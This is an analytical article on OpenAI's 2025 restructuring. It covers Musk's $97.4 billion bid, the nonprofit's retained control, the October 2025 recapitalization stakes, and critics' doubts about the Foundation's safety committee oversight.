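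### Musk's $97.4 billion offer

On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered to buy OpenAI's operating assets. Mathews (2025) gives the terms in *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*: $97.375 billion in cash, a deadline of 10 May, and access to OpenAI's books and facilities. Altman refused the same day and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion.

Eric Newcomer and Renbarger discussed the offer in the Newcomer Podcast episode *Elon Musk's Boisterous OpenAI Bid*. The episode's description calls the offer the "deal that wasn't" and says it felt "less like an offer and more of a statement" of Musk's frustration with a competitor's conversion. The description was right that no deal followed, and Musk can hardly have expected Altman to agree to one.

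Musk's bid could still affect the conversion, even though OpenAI was certain to refuse it. To convert, OpenAI had to pay the nonprofit fair value for what it gave up. The Financial Times had reported in January that this might be about $30 billion. Obsolete argued that Musk was setting a minimum price, because the directors would now have to explain why they should accept less than $97.4 billion. Buyers usually pay 20% to 30% extra for control of a company, and sometimes as much as 70%. At the $300 billion valuation OpenAI was then discussing with investors, a premium of 20% to 70% would make control alone worth $60 billion to $210 billion.

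Musk's offer was 62% of the $157 billion valuation from OpenAI's last funding round, but only 32% of a $300 billion valuation. Eight months later the nonprofit received 26% of a company worth $500 billion. That stake was worth $130 billion, a third more than Musk offered and over four times the rumoured $30 billion. The nonprofit also kept its power to appoint the company's directors, which it would have lost in a sale, but it received shares instead of the cash Musk had offered.

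There is little evidence that Musk's bid caused the increase. The Information had reported in October 2024, four months before the bid, that OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit at least 25%. The final share was almost the same, and much of the increase in dollars came from OpenAI's rising valuation. The attorneys general also hired their own financial advisers to check that the terms were fair. Musk's offer may have made it harder for OpenAI to settle on a lower share, but there is no public evidence that it did.

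The bid may have had more influence on control. A week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help it "fend off" an unwanted takeover, as Not For Private Gain noted. The nonprofit eventually received such rights. If Musk's offer encouraged that idea, it helped preserve the nonprofit's control.

### The retreat of May 2025

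On 5 May 2025 Altman told staff that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. He said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general, according to O'Brien and Beaty (2025) in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. The business would still become a PBC and drop its caps on profit.

Two days later, Dotan (2025) called this "a retreat" in *Sam Altman Tries Bending the World to OpenAI's Will*. OpenAI did retreat on control, but it gave up little on money, because removing the caps was what investors most wanted. Altman said the new plan was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise", and the rounds that followed support his claim. They also undermine what OpenAI had said in December. Investors did insist on conventional equity, but they were willing to buy it from a company with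 a very unusual structure.

Dotan saw the episode as typical of Altman, who liked to announce things before settling the details. He cited a 2019 blog post in which Altman declared himself chairman of Y Combinator, although the firm's partners had reportedly never agreed to it. If so, that would explain why the chairmanship came to nothing. The comparison fits the December plan better than the May one, whose main terms survived.

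OpenAI still needed approval from the attorneys general and Microsoft. In September 2025, *Oracle's Unlikely Journey to Data Center Darling* (Dotan, Renbarger and Weber, 2025) mentioned that OpenAI was discussing "a nuclear option" in case California's governor, Gavin Newsom, balked at the conversion. Newcomer later wrote that Altman and Bret Taylor had won Bonta over partly by promising to keep the company in California, which suggests that the "nuclear option" was to leave the state. According to Fortune (2025), the talks with Microsoft took nearly a year and were the main obstacle.

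### Who owns OpenAI and who appoints its directors

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. Microsoft received 27% of OpenAI Group, worth about $135 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation received 26%. Employees and other investors hold the remaining stake of about 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Altman reportedly took no shares. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

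The Foundation owns slightly less of the company than Microsoft does, but controls it through a special class of shares. Only the Foundation can appoint directors. Directors can be dismissed by the Foundation or by two thirds of the shareholders, but shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The table compares the outcome with the old structure and the December plan, following Not For Private Gain.

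| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |
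| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Yes | No | No |

It is hard to say whether 26% was a fair price, because that depends on how much profit OpenAI would have made above the caps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit deserved more than half the shares. The old arrangement would have given the nonprofit most of the money if AGI makes OpenAI trillions, but if profits never pass the caps, a quarter of the company is worth far more than the right to any excess.

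Weber and colleagues wrote that the Foundation would be "incredibly wealthy on paper, though it won't have much cash". Taylor (2025), by contrast, promised in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society against AI's risks, but gave no dates. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, and it had made $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about $1 in grants for every $4,000 in holdings. Newcomer's description fits so far, though the Foundation had held the new shares for only two months of that year.

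### The dispute over control

Weber and colleagues also thought it "a bit disingenuous" of OpenAI to present the PBC as a guarantee of good behaviour, because a PBC's duties are "mostly general and self-reported". This is true of PBCs in general, and Delaware doesn't require them to report to the public. But their criticism leaves out the 20 conditions that the attorneys general imposed, of which Newcomer mentioned only the promise to stay in California.

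On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior executives must meet with the attorneys general's staff every quarter. It must also give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would reduce the Foundation's rights. If OpenAI breaks these terms, the attorneys general can sue.

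Critics doubt that the people who hold these powers will use them. When the recapitalization took effect, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. These directors therefore appoint themselves to the company's board, which makes their oversight weak. Not For Private Gain warned that if they become loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint them would do little except protect against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The warrant creates another conflict because it rewards the Foundation for rapid growth, even though its safety committee may need to slow the company down.

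Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote that statement, raised a practical problem in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded a week after the deal. The safety committee then had four part-time members and no permanent staff, and blocking a release could cost the company billions. Whitmer still thought the terms were much better than the December plan. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who also signed the statement, agreed, even though Encode had argued that control of AGI was not for sale and, under the deal, the nonprofit lost its exclusive claim to it.

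The old structure sets a low standard for judging the new one. In November 2023 the nonprofit board had complete control on paper, yet it lost a fight with staff and investors within five days. The safety committee has a narrower power, but it can hold back a single model without dismissing anyone, and the attorneys general can now step in if it fails to act. However, the attorneys general would first have to learn that the committee should have acted, and the documents that define its powers were still partly secret when the deal closed.
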